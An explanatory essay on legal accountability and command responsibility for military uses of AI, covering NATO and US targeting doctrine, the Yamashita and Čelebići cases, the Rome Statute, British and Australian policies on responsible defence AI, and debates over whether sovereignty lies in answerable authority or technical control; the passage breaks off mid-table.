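# Accountability and command responsibility for military AI decisions

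## Chains of command, command responsibility and the uses of AI in war

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to identify possible targets in surveillance data, to advise commanders and, in some weapons, to select what to hit. Each use raises the questions of who has authority, the legal right to decide, and who has accountability, the duty to explain a decision and bear its consequences. When people make the decisions, armies have long answered both questions through the chain of command, the line of superiors and subordinates along which orders and responsibility run. A pilot can trace the order to bomb a bridge back through a squadron and a headquarters to a government. If the bombing was unlawful, an investigator can follow the same line to find out who knew what.

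The investigator would mostly apply international humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict. It requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, refrain from attacking when the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage, and take precautions to spare civilians. Serious violations are war crimes, for which individuals can go to prison.

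### From political authorisation to attack

NATO's 2021 targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, sets out how the alliance decides whether to bomb a target such as an ammunition depot on the edge of a town. The North Atlantic Council, on which the member governments sit, first approves the rules of engagement (the orders that fix when and how troops may use force) and the target sets (the classes of things that the force may attack). Authority then passes through the Supreme Allied Commander Europe to the commanders below, with control "delegated as low as is reasonably possible". Each contributing state's national law still binds its troops throughout, and a host nation must consent to targeting on its soil.

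If ammunition depots fall within an approved set, a member state or one of the force's component commands can put a particular depot on the candidate target list. Analysts establish what it is, where it is, what it does, why it matters and what it looks like, then collect the minimum intelligence that planners need for an attack. Once validated, the depot moves to the joint target list or a restricted list, and only then can it be considered for the list of targets nominated for attack.

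Validating a target does not establish that attacking it would be lawful. NATO doctrine states explicitly that the word "target" does not imply permission to engage, and that a legal assessment must precede any engagement. For the depot, this means asking whether the building serves the enemy's forces, how many townspeople an explosion would probably kill or injure, whether that number would be excessive, and whether a different weapon or hour would spare them. The assessment draws on an estimate of collateral damage. A legal adviser gives an opinion, and the commander decides.

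The commander's decision is easy to find in the American version of the process because it has its own phase. A student guide from the US Joint Chiefs of Staff divides the targeting cycle into six phases: the commander's objectives, target development, analysis of the available weapons, "Commander's Decision and Force Assignment", mission planning and execution, and assessment of the result. The aircrew sent to attack the depot still has decisions to make. The crew has to break off if a school bus has stopped at the gate or the depot turns out to be a grain warehouse.

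Much wartime killing happens outside these stages. The NATO procedures do not cover close combat or limit self-defence, and a separate annex deals with time-sensitive targets, such as a missile launcher that may drive away within minutes. The depot example is the slow case, in which the most people have a chance to object.

AI enters mainly between the political authorisation and the commander's approval, where most of the work is sorting information. Software can search more imagery than any team of analysts, propose and rank targets, estimate the harm to people nearby, or match a weapon to a building. Gerald Mako, a researcher at the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, describes drone operations in which the AI navigates or suggests targets and an operator must authorise each strike, in the Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* (2026). He also points to Israel's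 use of AI-generated targets in the war in Gaza. The legal position changes when AI operates inside the weapon after the commander's approval.

### Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons

A decision-support system is AI that analyses, ranks or recommends while a person decides. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human action. The same image-recognition program could serve in either. It could mark a vehicle on a screen in a headquarters, where an officer decides what to do about it, or it could run in a munition that attacks the vehicle when the program detects it.

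Decision-support systems and autonomous weapons differ in when a human makes the last decision. An officer using a decision-support system decides about a particular object after seeing the machine's output, while an officer launching an autonomous weapon approves a kind of target, an area and a period of time before the machine has selected anything. The judgements that the law requires about a particular vehicle on a particular road must then be either built into those limits or left to the machine.

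Autonomy in this sense is old. Mako counts naval and land mines among the earliest examples, since they react to pressure or magnetism with nobody watching. The 1997 Ottawa Convention bans anti-personnel mines because they cannot tell a soldier from a child. In *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability*, Masoud Zamani classifies modern systems' degrees of autonomy by the human's role. With a person "in the loop", the system needs authorisation before it uses lethal force; with a person "on the loop", it acts alone under supervision; with the person "out of the loop", it has no human input once activated. Loitering munitions such as the Israeli Harop and the Turkish Kargu-2 can fit more than one of these classes. They circle over an area for long periods and, depending on how their users set them up, may wait for an operator or attack when preset conditions are met.

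### The trial of General Yamashita

Command responsibility makes a superior criminally liable for subordinates' crimes that the superior failed to prevent or punish. The modern doctrine dates from the trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita, who commanded the Japanese Fourteenth Army Group in the Philippines in the last year of the Second World War. His troops massacred civilians and starved and executed prisoners. A US military commission in Manila tried him from October to December 1945 on 123 allegations, the first of which concerned more than 25,000 civilians in Batangas Province.

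The charge, as the law report *Trial of General Tomoyuki Yamashita* records it, was that he had "failed to discharge his duty as commander" to control his men and had permitted their crimes. Prosecutors argued that atrocities so widespread, and so often led by officers, must have come to his notice, and that if they had not, he had made no adequate effort to find out. They also compared him to a man in control of a "dangerous instrumentality", who is answerable for the damage if he does not take proper care of it. (Lawyers now have the reverse problem, whether a machine can count as a subordinate.)

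Yamashita argued that he had known nothing of the crimes. The American offensive had wrecked his communications and used up his staff's time, and naval units involved in the massacres in Manila had only recently come under his tactical command. The evidence about his knowledge conflicted, and the commission convicted him without expressly finding that he knew. The commission's president said it would be absurd to consider a commander a murderer because one of his soldiers had committed a murder, but that a commander may be criminally liable where such crimes are widespread and he makes no effective attempt to discover and control them. The commission found that Yamashita had not controlled his troops "as was required by the circumstances" and sentenced him to hang. His lawyers protested that it had invented a crime to punish ordinary negligence.

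The US Supreme Court let the conviction stand in *In re Yamashita* (1946). The majority declined to weigh the evidence and ruled only that the law of war requires a commander to take the measures within his power to restrain his troops. It relied in part on the Hague rules of 1907, under which a lawful armed force must be "commanded by a person responsible for his subordinates". Justice Frank Murphy dissented, writing that American forces had done all they could to destroy Yamashita's control over his army and had then condemned him for lacking it. He also objected that the Hague phrase did not specify to whom a commander was responsible or in what sense, and he cited legal writers who disagreed about its meaning, one of whom thought it probably meant answerable to some higher authority. The US Army executed Yamashita nineteen days after the ruling.

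Murphy was outvoted, but his objection has lasted. Later law kept the commander's duty but tied guilt more closely to what the commander could know and do.

### The elements of command responsibility

The Geneva Conventions of 1949 contain no rule on command responsibility, but states included one in Additional Protocol I, a treaty of 1977. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, explains the rule in *Command Responsibility and Failure to Act*. Article 87 requires commanders to prevent breaches by their subordinates, suppress them where necessary and report them. Article 86 makes superiors liable if they knew of a breach, or had information from which they should have concluded that one was happening or about to happen, and did not do what was feasible to stop it. The ICRC also regards the doctrine as customary law,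 which binds states whether or not they have signed a treaty. This matters for the United States, which has ratified neither the Protocol nor the later statute of the International Criminal Court.

The fullest working-out came from the tribunal that the United Nations set up for crimes in the former Yugoslavia (ICTY). Its judgment on the Čelebići prison camp in Bosnia, which the ICTY's *The Prosecutor v. Zejnil Delalic, Zdravko Mucic* (1998) summarises, was the first since the Second World War in which an international court applied the doctrine. The judges required proof of three elements:

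1. a relationship of superior and subordinate;
2. that the superior knew, or had reason to know, of a crime that a subordinate was about to commit or had committed;
3. that the superior did not take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent the crime or punish the perpetrator.

The outcome shows how much liability as a superior can depend on proof of authority. The trial judges found Zdravko Mučić guilty as a superior of killings and torture and sentenced him to seven years. Hazim Delić was not liable as a superior because the prosecution had not proved that he held a superior's authority, but he received twenty years for what he had done himself.

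The test for a superior-subordinate relationship is effective control, the "material ability to prevent or punish criminal conduct". Formal authority is neither necessary nor sufficient. The IRMCT's *Superior responsibility* (the case-law database of the tribunal's successor body) quotes at length from the appeal judgment in the case of the Bosnian general Enver Hadžihasanović, which shows how strict the test can be. A detachment of foreign and local fighters called El Mujahedin had fought beside the general's corps, which had chosen to use it and had benefited from it. The trial judges thought that the corps commanders had thereby taken on full responsibility. The appeal judges disagreed, since fighting alongside a unit and benefiting from it amounts to cooperation, which may fall well short of control. They also found that prosecutors could not prove Hadžihasanović's control of the detachment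 by showing that nobody else commanded it.

Under the Čelebići judgment, a superior's knowledge of crimes can never be presumed. He has "reason to know" if information available to him points to a risk of crimes and shows the need for further inquiry. Past crimes that he left unpunished may amount to such a warning, but not automatically, according to the IRMCT extracts. He is expected to take the measures within his practical power, even if they go beyond his formal legal competence. Disciplinary action or a report to a competent prosecutor can be enough. The judges did not require proof that the superior's inaction had caused the crime, because a failure to punish comes after the crime and cannot have caused it.

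Article 28 of the Rome Statute, the founding treaty of the International Criminal Court (ICC), keeps this structure with some changes. It has one rule for military commanders and people who effectively act as commanders, and a more lenient one for civilian superiors. It also requires that the subordinates' crimes come "as a result of" the superior's failure to exercise proper control. The biggest change concerns the knowledge required of the superior, which different legal instruments have worded differently.

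| Rule | What suffices if the superior did not actually know |
|---|---|
| Additional Protocol I, Article 86 | Information from which the superior should have drawn the conclusion |
| Yugoslavia tribunal, Article 7(3) | "Had reason to know": information in hand that called for inquiry |
| Rome Statute, Article 28, military commanders | "Should have known", given the circumstances at the time |
| Rome Statute, Article 28, civilian superiors | Conscious disregard of information that clearly indicated the crimes |

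The ICRC treats the first three as variants of constructive knowledge, in which the law treats a person who ought to have known as if he did know. The ICTY judges distinguished between them more sharply. Because the Protocol's drafters had considered and rejected the words "should have known", the judges asked what information the superior actually had. On that reading, a commander who received no warning is not guilty, but under the Rome Statute's wording he may be, if a commander in his position ought to have found out. This difference matters most for commanders who do not ask questions. The drafting history supports the tribunal's view that these are different standards.

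### Other ways to answer for a strike

A commander who orders an unlawful attack is liable for the order itself, so prosecutors do not need command responsibility, though they can allege both. In June 2024, judges at the International Criminal Court issued arrest warrants for Sergei Shoigu, Russia's former defence minister, and Valery Gerasimov, the chief of its general staff, over missile strikes on Ukraine's electricity network. The court's announcement, *Situation in Ukraine* (2024), gives three alternative or cumulative grounds: that the men committed the crimes jointly or through others, that they ordered them, and that they failed to control the forces under their command. The judges found reasonable grounds to believe these allegations, but no trial has tested them.

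Under Article 30 of the International Criminal Court's statute, a person who orders a crime must usually have acted with intent and knowledge, a higher bar than "should have known". Obedience excuses a subordinate who carries out the order only if the subordinate had a legal duty to obey and did not know that the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. These rules are the closest fit for most uses of decision-support AI. An officer who approves a strike that a system has recommended is making his or her own decision, and a court would first ask what that officer knew and intended. Command responsibility applies to the superior who let a subordinate approve such strikes unlawfully.

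Much military wrongdoing never reaches a criminal court. Article 86 covers "penal or disciplinary responsibility", and the Guide to Humanitarian Law points out that a commander can violate the law of war by conduct that falls outside the ICC's definitions of war crimes. The armed forces handle disciplinary accountability internally, and it can lead to a reprimand, a demotion or the loss of a command. Yamashita drew this distinction at his trial, accepting that a commander who had done everything possible to prevent a crime would still owe his superiors an administrative account of it. Political accountability also lies outside the courts. A minister explains a strike to a parliament and may have to resign over it even if it was lawful.

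State responsibility differs from all of these because the state itself must answer for the breach. *Retaining Human Responsibility in the Development and Use of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Bo, Bruun and Boulanin, 2022) describes it as a framework of collective responsibility. It covers any breach of the state's international obligations by people whose conduct is attributable to the state, whereas individual criminal responsibility covers only certain serious violations. A state can therefore owe reparation for a strike even if nobody committed a war crime, and making reparation does not shield an officer from prosecution.

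### Where AI strains the rules

All of this law assumes that people understand roughly what they are setting in motion, and AI can weaken that assumption at several points. Zamani notes that a machine fits badly into a relationship of superior and subordinate, and that a commander without technical training may be unable to foresee what a learning system will do, which makes it hard to say what that commander "should have known". Sometimes even the engineers cannot explain a particular output. Responsibility also spreads over more people, including programmers, buyers, testers and operators, many of whom are far from the battlefield. Governments meeting under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons have agreed that accountability cannot pass to machines and that weapons must operate within "a responsible chain of human command and control". But Bo and colleagues observe that it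 remains unclear what such a chain looks like for an autonomous weapon.

People who accept that much still disagree about what gives a state sovereignty over military AI, meaning its standing to decide for itself how AI serves its defence. Some say it lies in lawful authority exercised by people who answer for it. Others put control of the technology first, which is hard to achieve for a state that buys its AI abroad. People also disagree about whether a supplier may restrict what a military does with its product, and whether a contract that permits "any lawful use" sets enough of a limit. Some lawyers would apply command responsibility to harm done through machines, while others see a responsibility gap, a case in which no person meets the conditions for blame. Still others worry less about the doctrine than about officers who approve recommendations without really deciding, or about states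 that rarely punish anyone for a wrongful strike, with or without AI.

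## Sovereignty as lawful authority exercised by people who answer for it

On one view, a state is sovereign over military AI when identifiable people decide how to use it under the state's own law and answer for the results. Who wrote the software and whose servers run it matter much less. A 2026 piece on The Cove, the Australian Army's website for professional discussion, comes close to stating this view plainly. It argues that Australian forces, even when they fight beside allies, answer to Australian law and to the Australian people, who give every strike its legitimacy. On this argument, an ally's targeting standard does not become Australia's.

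The article's example is a coalition operation at 2.47 am. An AI model that a partner country supplied recommends a strike on one of seven targets on a changing list. The partner's intelligence staff, whom the Australian commander has never met, have spent sixteen hours working out the target's habits. The model's confidence is 0.94. The commander has ninety seconds to decide and asks the Australian legal officer whether they are working to the partner's standard or their own.

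Nearly everything technical here is foreign. If this view of sovereignty is right, the strike is still an Australian decision, because the person who makes it holds authority under Australian law and will have to explain it to Australians.

### Capability, control, authority and accountability

Disputes about sovereignty over AI tend to confuse four things that can exist separately: capability to act, technical control, authority and accountability. Capability to act is the means to produce a military effect, regardless of who has the right to order it. Technical control is the practical power to start, stop, alter, inspect or withhold a system. Neither gives a person authority, which must be traceable to a constitution, a statute or a delegated order. Mutineers who seize a missile battery can fire it and control every part of it, but they have no authority over it. A defence minister may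 have authority over the same battery without knowing how to operate it. A person can also hold lawful authority without being accountable, in a state so secretive that nobody ever asks how he used it.

Software makes it easier to confuse technical control with legal authority. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that the protocols AI agents use to identify themselves to one another can establish that an agent exists and had technical permission for its actions, but not under what legal authority it acted or whether anyone validly granted that authority. An access log therefore settles a question about technical control without settling whether the agent had legal authority.

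Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, similarly distinguishes accountability from traceability, the ability to reconstruct from logs and data records how a system reached an output. He thinks AI may well leave a better record than a frightened human would. That record is evidence, but a person still has to answer for what it shows.

Three invented cases show how the four can separate.

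| Case | Capability to act | Technical control | Authority | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A state builds its own targeting system and names nobody to decide on its use | Yes | Complete | Nobody can trace it to a person | None |
| A state leases a foreign system and puts it under a named commander who keeps full records | Yes, while the lease lasts | Shared with the supplier | The commander's, under the state's own law | The commander's, and that of his or her superiors |
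| A supplier can switch off a system that it has no right to command | None of its own, though it can remove the state's | The power to stop the system | None over military operations | To its owners and under its contract, but not for the choice of targets |

The state owns the home-built system by any test, but after a bad strike its parliament could find nobody to question, and it is hard to say that the state, rather than some unknown part of it, decided anything. With the leased system, a foreign company may be able to alter or withdraw the software, but one commander had the right to decide and can show what he or she knew at the time. People who put authority first count the use of the leased system as sovereign, which is probably their most contested judgment.

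A supplier that can switch off a military AI system is a harder case for this view of sovereignty than it looks. Switching the system off does not give the company the authority to order an attack, which stays with the state's commanders. But a commander whose system shuts down in the middle of an operation may be unable to use that authority. People who treat sovereignty as control of the technology start from this problem.

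### The case for putting authority first

The main argument for the view is that a decision belongs to a country when people with a recognised right to make it do so, and when voters, legislators and courts can afterwards ask those people to explain it. This is what makes a government's decision to send troops abroad the country's own, and where the equipment came from hardly matters. An air force that flies imported jets on its own government's orders is fighting its own war. If AI differs from jets, it is probably because AI does part of the deciding, which gives a state even more reason to insist that a person with legal authority makes the decision and cannot blame the machine for it.

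The law of war supports the same conclusion because its duties fall on people. For example, somebody has to judge whether the expected civilian harm is excessive. CCW GGE (2019), a summary from the UN expert group on autonomous weapons, records the view of many delegations that only humans can comply with that law.

A test of sovereignty that required countries to build the most advanced AI would also be impractical, because few do, and most of the world's armed forces would be left without sovereignty. A small state can meet the test of answerable authority through its own statutes, training and record-keeping. Building everything at home does not guarantee that a large state will meet it.

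The weak point, which The Cove concedes, is that Australian doctrine has published no standard for a commander who acts on an AI recommendation. The United States requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", Britain refers to human control through "context-appropriate human involvement", and NATO refers to clear human responsibility. These standards all rest on the same law of war, but they imply different procedures, training and records. According to the article, Australians deployed with partners work to whichever standard the partner has built into the tool. Australian law still determines who makes the decision, but the tool's designers have partly shaped how it is made, so Australia keeps its authority without fully using it.

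The article's remedies are procedures for units to try. Before a strike, a legal officer would run through five questions, including whether Australian rules of engagement permit it, regardless of the standard the tool reflects. Afterwards, the unit would record the model, its confidence, the checks people made and any doubts about the training data. These steps would require few resources, but the legal officer in the article's own example has only thirty seconds to advise, which is little time to answer five questions.

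### From the UN talks to national policy

The UN agreement on a responsible chain of human command and control dates from 2019, when the states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted guiding principles on lethal autonomous weapons. The text, as reprinted by the campaign group Article 36 (2019), asks states to consider human responsibility across a weapon's whole life cycle, and to ensure accountability for developing and deploying it as well as for using it. (The campaign group takes its name from the treaty article that requires legal reviews of new weapons.)

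According to the campaign group Article 36, the expert group had finished nearly all of this text in 2018, and the 2019 version added only one paragraph. France and Germany then presented the list elsewhere as a political declaration, which in the campaigners' view let the two countries argue that they had followed through on earlier assertions. The suspicion was reasonable, since the phrase committed governments to little, which is partly why they could agree on it.

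The phrase does not specify to whom the chain is responsible, a vagueness that Justice Murphy also found in the Hague rule on responsible commanders. It also does not settle how close to the attack a human must decide, although the CCW GGE summary shows that at least one participant had argued for judgements close to it in time.

By December 2025 the expert group had a more definite negotiating draft (CCW GGE, 2025). It keeps the responsible chain of command and adds that a human must assess the legal obligations, particularly as they apply to the effects of the functions that identify, select and engage targets. The draft is not binding. At the convention's review conference in November 2026, Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, and states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" of unsettled legal status (Løvold, 2026, *Russia and the United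 States block legal rules on AI weapons*). *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (JURIST, 2026) also attributes the outcome to American and Russian opposition. The chain of command for autonomous weapons therefore remains an agreed principle without its own treaty.

Meanwhile, allied governments had adopted the idea in their own policies. NATO adopted principles for the responsible use of AI in October 2021 and revised them in July 2024. In November 2023 the United States issued the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. The declaration ties accountability to the use of AI within a responsible human chain of command and control, in almost the same words as the UN formula. It has no legal force, but other states may endorse it, as Australia did.

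Unlike these texts, the UK Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936), issued in November 2024, assigns duties to specific officials. Each major defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO) to make sure that its AI projects have proper ethical assurance. The organisation's board sends a yearly statement, backed by auditable evidence, to one of the ministry's top civil servants. When a system moves from developers to users, the outgoing RAISO must ensure that the receiving organisation has working arrangements for accountability, and the incoming RAISO must understand and accept the risk.

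The directive also sets out who may approve a project, based on how serious its ethical risks remain once safeguards are in place. Decisions on lesser risks stay within the organisation, while those on the most serious go to the second permanent secretary or, exceptionally, to ministers. The stated reason for keeping evidence of these decisions is to let officials assure ministers, and through them Parliament, that the use of AI is safe and within policy. Accountability therefore extends beyond the armed forces to elected politicians, as the view of sovereignty described here requires.

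JSP 936 is also relevant to the leased system in the table. Before a British organisation uses AI that someone else developed, its RAISO must be satisfied that the product meets UK policy. British legal and ethical rules apply wherever British forces use it. The ministry thus treats foreign origin as a reason for more checking, but does not require technical independence for lawful use.

### Australia's Accountable Officer

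Australia went furthest in attaching responsibility to a particular person. An earlier federal AI policy required government agencies to nominate accountable officials but exempted defence and the intelligence agencies, Brookes reported in *New govt AI use policy mandates accountability*. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, published in March 2026, filled most of that gap. Every function that uses AI must now have an identifiable official, the Accountable Officer, who is accountable for its actions, outcomes and decisions.

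The Accountable Officer is the person accountable for a capability at its current stage of life, so one official may hold the role during acquisition and another once the system enters service. The policy gives capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities as examples. Officials must document each transfer. Before the transfer, the outgoing officer must record the system's risks, limitations and controls and communicate them to the successor. The Accountable Officer also chooses the form of human control, ensures that users are suitably trained, and reports on how Defence detects and corrects unintended bias or harm.

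Suppose Defence buys a program that picks out military vehicles in drone footage. A design authority is its Accountable Officer while engineers adapt it, then hands it over to a capability manager. The capability manager delegates the power to use it down the chain of command under the Public Governance, Performance and Accountability Act 2013, the federal statute that governs the conduct of public bodies, and documents the delegation. If the program mislabels a bus as a troop carrier and an officer approves a strike on it, the officer answers for the approval. The design authority answers for any known limitation they left out of the handover. The capability manager remains accountable for the outcome, because delegating authority does not change the accountability of the person who delegated it.

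Filler cites US Navy Regulations, under which a captain answers for the ship even while asleep in her cabin. If the ship collides with another through negligence, the navy relieves her of command. He adds that leaders lose their posts for failing to build an organisation that can act responsibly without constant supervision, not for every failure. The Australian policy requires roughly the same of someone who gives other people an AI system to use.

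The policy states that nobody can transfer accountability to a technology, but gives no argument for it. One reason for the rule is that, although a system can generate a log and some can generate an explanation, no system has a career or liberty to lose or an electorate to face. Another is that if officers could pass accountability to a machine, they would have most reason to do so for the decisions that looked riskiest.

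The policy is less clear about how the Accountable Officer relates to the commander in the coalition headquarters. Its examples are posts that own or develop a capability, and a person can hold one without ever approving a strike. The policy connects the two roles by letting Accountable Officers delegate through the chain of command, but, as The Cove objects, it does not set a standard for judging the commander at the end of that chain. An inquiry could quickly identify the people responsible and still have little basis for judging their conduct.

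An Accountable Officer who answered only to other officers would satisfy little beyond military discipline. The Australian Department of Defence lists the outside bodies that oversee it, including parliamentary committees, the Auditor-General and, for the intelligence agencies, an Inspector-General. These bodies existed before the policy and have a general remit. The claim that commanders answer to the Australian people depends at least as much on them as on the new post.

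Blycha and colleagues propose writing the Australian rules into the software. Defence would register each AI capability in a legal registry, with a digital instrument recording the Accountable Officer and the limits of the authority delegated. Anyone further down the chain would receive a credential that could narrow those limits but never widen them. The system would check each proposed act against its instrument before acting, and would either refuse an act outside the limits or refer it to a named commander. A drone that lost contact would lose its authority once it left a set area or a set time ran out. Blycha and colleagues list empirical validation among the open questions. The design would produce an excellent record of who was entitled to do what, but an investigator would still have to establish whether the Accountable Officer understood what he was authorising.

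### Named officers without real power

A critic can accept all of this and still suspect that an army names an officer mainly to have someone to blame. Filler describes how this might happen with fast systems. People stay in the process as bottlenecks who are liable but cannot in practice intervene, while senior leaders plead that they lacked knowledge, control or access to the evidence, so the blame falls on those at the bottom. He calls AI a "moral car wash" when its confidence scores and validation steps let leaders feel that a killing was technically authorised and so not quite their own act.

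The title of the British posts can suggest more control than their holders have. *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), by the UK Ministry of Defence, calls the RAISO role "strategic and facilitative". It says RAISOs do not develop, test or certify AI systems or deploy them on operations, and do not control every relevant part of their organisations. The ministry also describes its whole effort on responsible AI as being at a formative stage. A RAISO can reasonably answer for whether the Army had a sound process for checking its AI, but not for a particular strike, and the ministry does not suggest otherwise. A politician under pressure might still point to the RAISO because the title includes the word "responsible".

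People who hold that sovereignty lies in answerable authority can reply that they require the same person to have both authority and accountability. An operator who takes the blame for a system he could neither question nor stop had only accountability, so the arrangement fails their standard. This is a good reply, but it makes the standard harder to meet than the official texts suggest, because the person named in a register also needs the power to refuse and enough time and information to use it. JSP 936 does contain a real power of this sort, since it requires the organisation to halt development or deployment where severe harm is occurring or significant harm is imminent, until it can manage the risk. The Cove ends by reminding its military readers that they can say no.

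Filler would place responsibility higher in the chain of command. If humans cannot react in time during an attack, the decisions that count are those senior people made earlier about which kinds of target a system may engage, where, and under what rules. A commander who authorises a system to act within such limits delegates the execution but remains responsible for it. Leaders who field a system that nobody can reliably understand in the conditions where it will be used are culpable for that choice. On this account, a gap in accountability always exists because an institution allowed it, intentionally or through neglect. The argument about who ought to be blamed is persuasive, but it does not establish how often armed forces hold those people responsible.

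### Designers, buyers and testers

Many people contribute to a strike that goes wrong. Filler gives the case of an algorithm trained in cities that reliably marks certain behaviour as hostile. In the countryside, the same behaviour is ordinary civilian life. The algorithm has worked as designed, and Filler blames the person who relied on its certification without judging the context. That seems too narrow, because people also chose the training data, certified the product and sent it to a rural war.

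British policy spreads responsibility more widely. Under JSP 936, the behaviour of an AI system is never solely the operator's responsibility, and the people who govern a project must identify who is responsible for each factor that contributes to the result, including the correctness of the training data. They must define the operating conditions the system is suitable for and tell its operators. If someone proposes using it in other conditions, they must check again how humans will control it and who will answer for it. In Filler's example, an investigator could ask whether anyone recorded that the algorithm had been trained only on cities, whether the commander received that warning, and who approved the move to the countryside.

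Spreading duties in this way need not dilute them, provided that each is specific enough for someone to fail at it. But even when nobody fails, a combination of adequate data, adequate tests and reasonable judgement by the commander can still kill a family. Australian policy covers this case, though severely, by making the Accountable Officer accountable for the outcome as well as for his or her own contribution. This accountability could hardly be criminal, since the officer may have done nothing wrong. It would have to mean explaining what happened, fixing the system and perhaps giving up the post.

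Some of the people with the most influence over the system are outside any military chain of command. The RAISO scheme covers the ministry's own organisations, and suppliers need not appoint such an officer, as the law firm Burges Salmon notes, although many have someone in a similar role. A company's engineers answer to their employer, and the company is accountable under its contract and ordinary law. The engineers can also change the product after the military has approved it. According to The Cove, lawyers disagree about whether a decision-support system needs a new legal review whenever its maker updates or retrains the underlying model. Without one, a commander could be answering for a system that differs from the one tested and accepted on their behalf. This problem seems more serious than the familiar complaint that too many people are involved, because careful record-keeping inside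 the armed forces does not fix it.

### Schwarz and the limits of compliance

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, objects to the overall direction of this work. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Schwarz, 2026), she grants that designing for responsibility and translating it into policy are important. But she argues that most of the work concerns what an AI system needs in order to comply with the law of war, and that much that is lawful is not ethical. She also argues that a label as loosely defined as "responsible AI" can erode the thinking it appears to stand for. She would instead begin by asking whether present conduct is likely to lead to a more violent future.

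She bases her argument on the Latin roots of "responsibility", which mean to pledge something in return. She takes being responsible to mean answering to a person who addresses you. In war, that includes everyone affected by the use of force, and they must be regarded as humans, not data points. Under British and Australian policy, however, accountability runs upwards to senior officials, ministers and parliaments, and a family in the blast area has no place in that chain. JSP 936 partly meets her standard because project teams must identify everyone a system affects, including the targets of military action, and assess what it may do to them, but this still falls well short of answering to them.

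Schwarz had argued more broadly in *On the new demise of ethics* (2025) that ethics has "taken a leave of absence" as AI becomes basic infrastructure for war. She also told Computer Weekly that companies with products to sell, and policymakers enamoured of the technology's potential, are drowning out people who urge restraint. If so, a well-documented chain of command could make matters worse by reassuring everyone that someone has dealt with the ethics.

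Filler shares much of her diagnosis. He also refuses to treat legal compliance as a substitute for judgement, and worries about violence that is "legally clean but ethically thin". But he disagrees with her about the remedy. A commander who rejects a more precise AI system out of caution may kill civilians whom it would have spared, so abstaining does not absolve anyone. The strength of this argument depends on whether such systems are more precise in the conditions of a particular war, which has to be shown each time.

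A defender of lawful authority can also reply that the view concerns who has the standing to decide and who must answer for the decision, and does not imply that a lawful decision is a good one. Schwarz's question also has to be put to someone. A minister who has to defend a programme in parliament can be asked whether it will make the next war more likely, but if the programme came out of a procurement system in which no one decided anything, there is no one to ask. Still, her criticism applies more strongly to the official texts than to the theory. Under those texts, officials must document risks, reviews, handovers and controls for each system, and the question of whether a country should be speeding up its killing at all does not arise at that level.

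## Sovereignty as control of the technology, and the case of foreign-made AI

Some people define sovereignty over military AI as control of the technology, so that a state is sovereign to the extent that it keeps technical control even if the supplier objects. They argue that defining sovereignty as answerable authority assumes the state controls its equipment. A commander may have the legal right to order a strike, and answer to a parliament for it, yet be able to do only what a foreign company's software allows. Maathuis and Cools (2025) note in *Digital Sovereignty Control Framework for Military AI-based Cyber Security* that states rarely define sovereignty in their digital strategies, although most uses of the word amount to control.

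### Authority without the means to use it

In early March 2025, days after a public quarrel between Presidents Trump and Zelensky at the White House, the United States stopped sharing intelligence with Ukraine. It also suspended Ukraine's access to commercial satellite images supplied through an American government programme. Sharing resumed about a week later, once Ukraine agreed to an American ceasefire proposal. Ukrainian officers kept full authority to order attacks throughout that week, but they had less information about what to attack.

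In October 2026, Ukraine reported that Starshield, a military satellite service that runs on SpaceX's Starlink network, had stopped working on fast-moving platforms, which hampered its use of interceptor drones. *Palantir says it cannot shut off NATO AI system* (Gray, 2026) reported that Ukrainian and European officials suspected a political motive, because Trump had demanded that Ukraine stop hitting Russian oil refineries. Nobody took responsibility, and Ukraine got no clear answer about who had removed the capability. SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, said that the US military decides the limits, and Trump said that it was not him, according to *Palantir Says NATO Maven AI Has No Kill Switch After Starlink* (Fox and Lion, 2026).

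Neither episode involved switching off an AI system. But a targeting model without fresh images is of little use, as is a drone without a communications link. A state could therefore own its model outright and be just as exposed to a cutoff.

A state that imports artillery shells runs a similar risk, and few people would say that it has given up its sovereignty. But a supplier can change an AI model after the sale, which it cannot do with a shell. The model may then rank targets differently or refuse to answer questions it used to answer, and its users may not notice. The supplier can therefore affect what the state decides as well as its means of carrying out those decisions. The F-35 fighter is an intermediate case. The United States manages the mission data files that help the aircraft recognise threats, and Australia cannot modify them independently, according to the Australian Institute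 of International Affairs' *Australia's Fight for Algorithmic Sovereignty*.

Commercial practice has deepened the dependence. Noah Sylvia writes in *Public–Private Relationships in European Defence Tech* that armed forces once bought a platform and kept it, but increasingly pay for a continuing service that includes updates and engineers. Three American companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) dominate the cloud computing on which European defence relies. Sylvia also lists cases in which companies withdrew services under public or government pressure. Microsoft cut some services to the Israeli military in 2025, and US sanctions on judges of the International Criminal Court left European citizens living in Europe unable to use their banks or email.

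Ukraine accepted its reliance on American companies early in the war because it needed them to keep the government running and to fight. One Ukrainian official told Sylvia, "We will either be destroyed or be controlled." People who see sovereignty mainly as authority can fairly reply that making this choice was itself a sovereign act. But it also left Ukraine with less freedom, and the critics argue that a state can give up sovereignty in this way without any change to its laws.

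### Wei and Shu's decision sovereignty

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) gives the most detailed version of the argument. It was written during the dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon over limits on military use. The paper defines decision sovereignty as a state's capacity to keep authoritative control over six elements of an AI-supported decision. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

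| Element | What the state must control | How a headquarters could lose it |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | Which kinds of output may inform which actions | The product presents a rough summary as if it were grounds for a strike |
| Routing | Which model or reviewer receives each task, and what happens if one fails | The supplier's software sends every image to the supplier's own model |
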